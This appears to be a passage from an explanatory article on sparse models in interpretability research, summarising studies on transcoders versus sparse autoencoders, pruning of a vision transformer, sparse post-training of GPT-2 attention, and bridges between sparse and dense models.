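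Because the neurons are known, the model can also be used to test methods that look for features. Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder with a *transcoder*, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. The transcoder's features were much closer to the vectors that the neurons write, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's features. However, this transcoder has almost the same design as the layer it imitates, including the eight active units. The test therefore favours the transcoder, and its advantage may be smaller in an ordinary model.

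Making an existing network sparse doesn't reliably have the same benefits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), removing 70% of a vision transformer's weights made its circuits larger. With 90% removed, the result depended on the ablation method. Under mean ablation, the sparse model's circuits took up 1.46 percentage points more of the network than the dense model's. Replacing activations with values from images of other classes instead gave a difference of only 0.18 points, which could easily be zero. The increase at 70% remained under both methods.

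Sparse training can also change the mechanism that researchers hoped to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to reduce the number of connections its attention heads use. On the name and Greater-Than tasks, only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after this training. An explanation of the sparse model may therefore not apply to the original.

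Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Both tests used a dense model with four layers.
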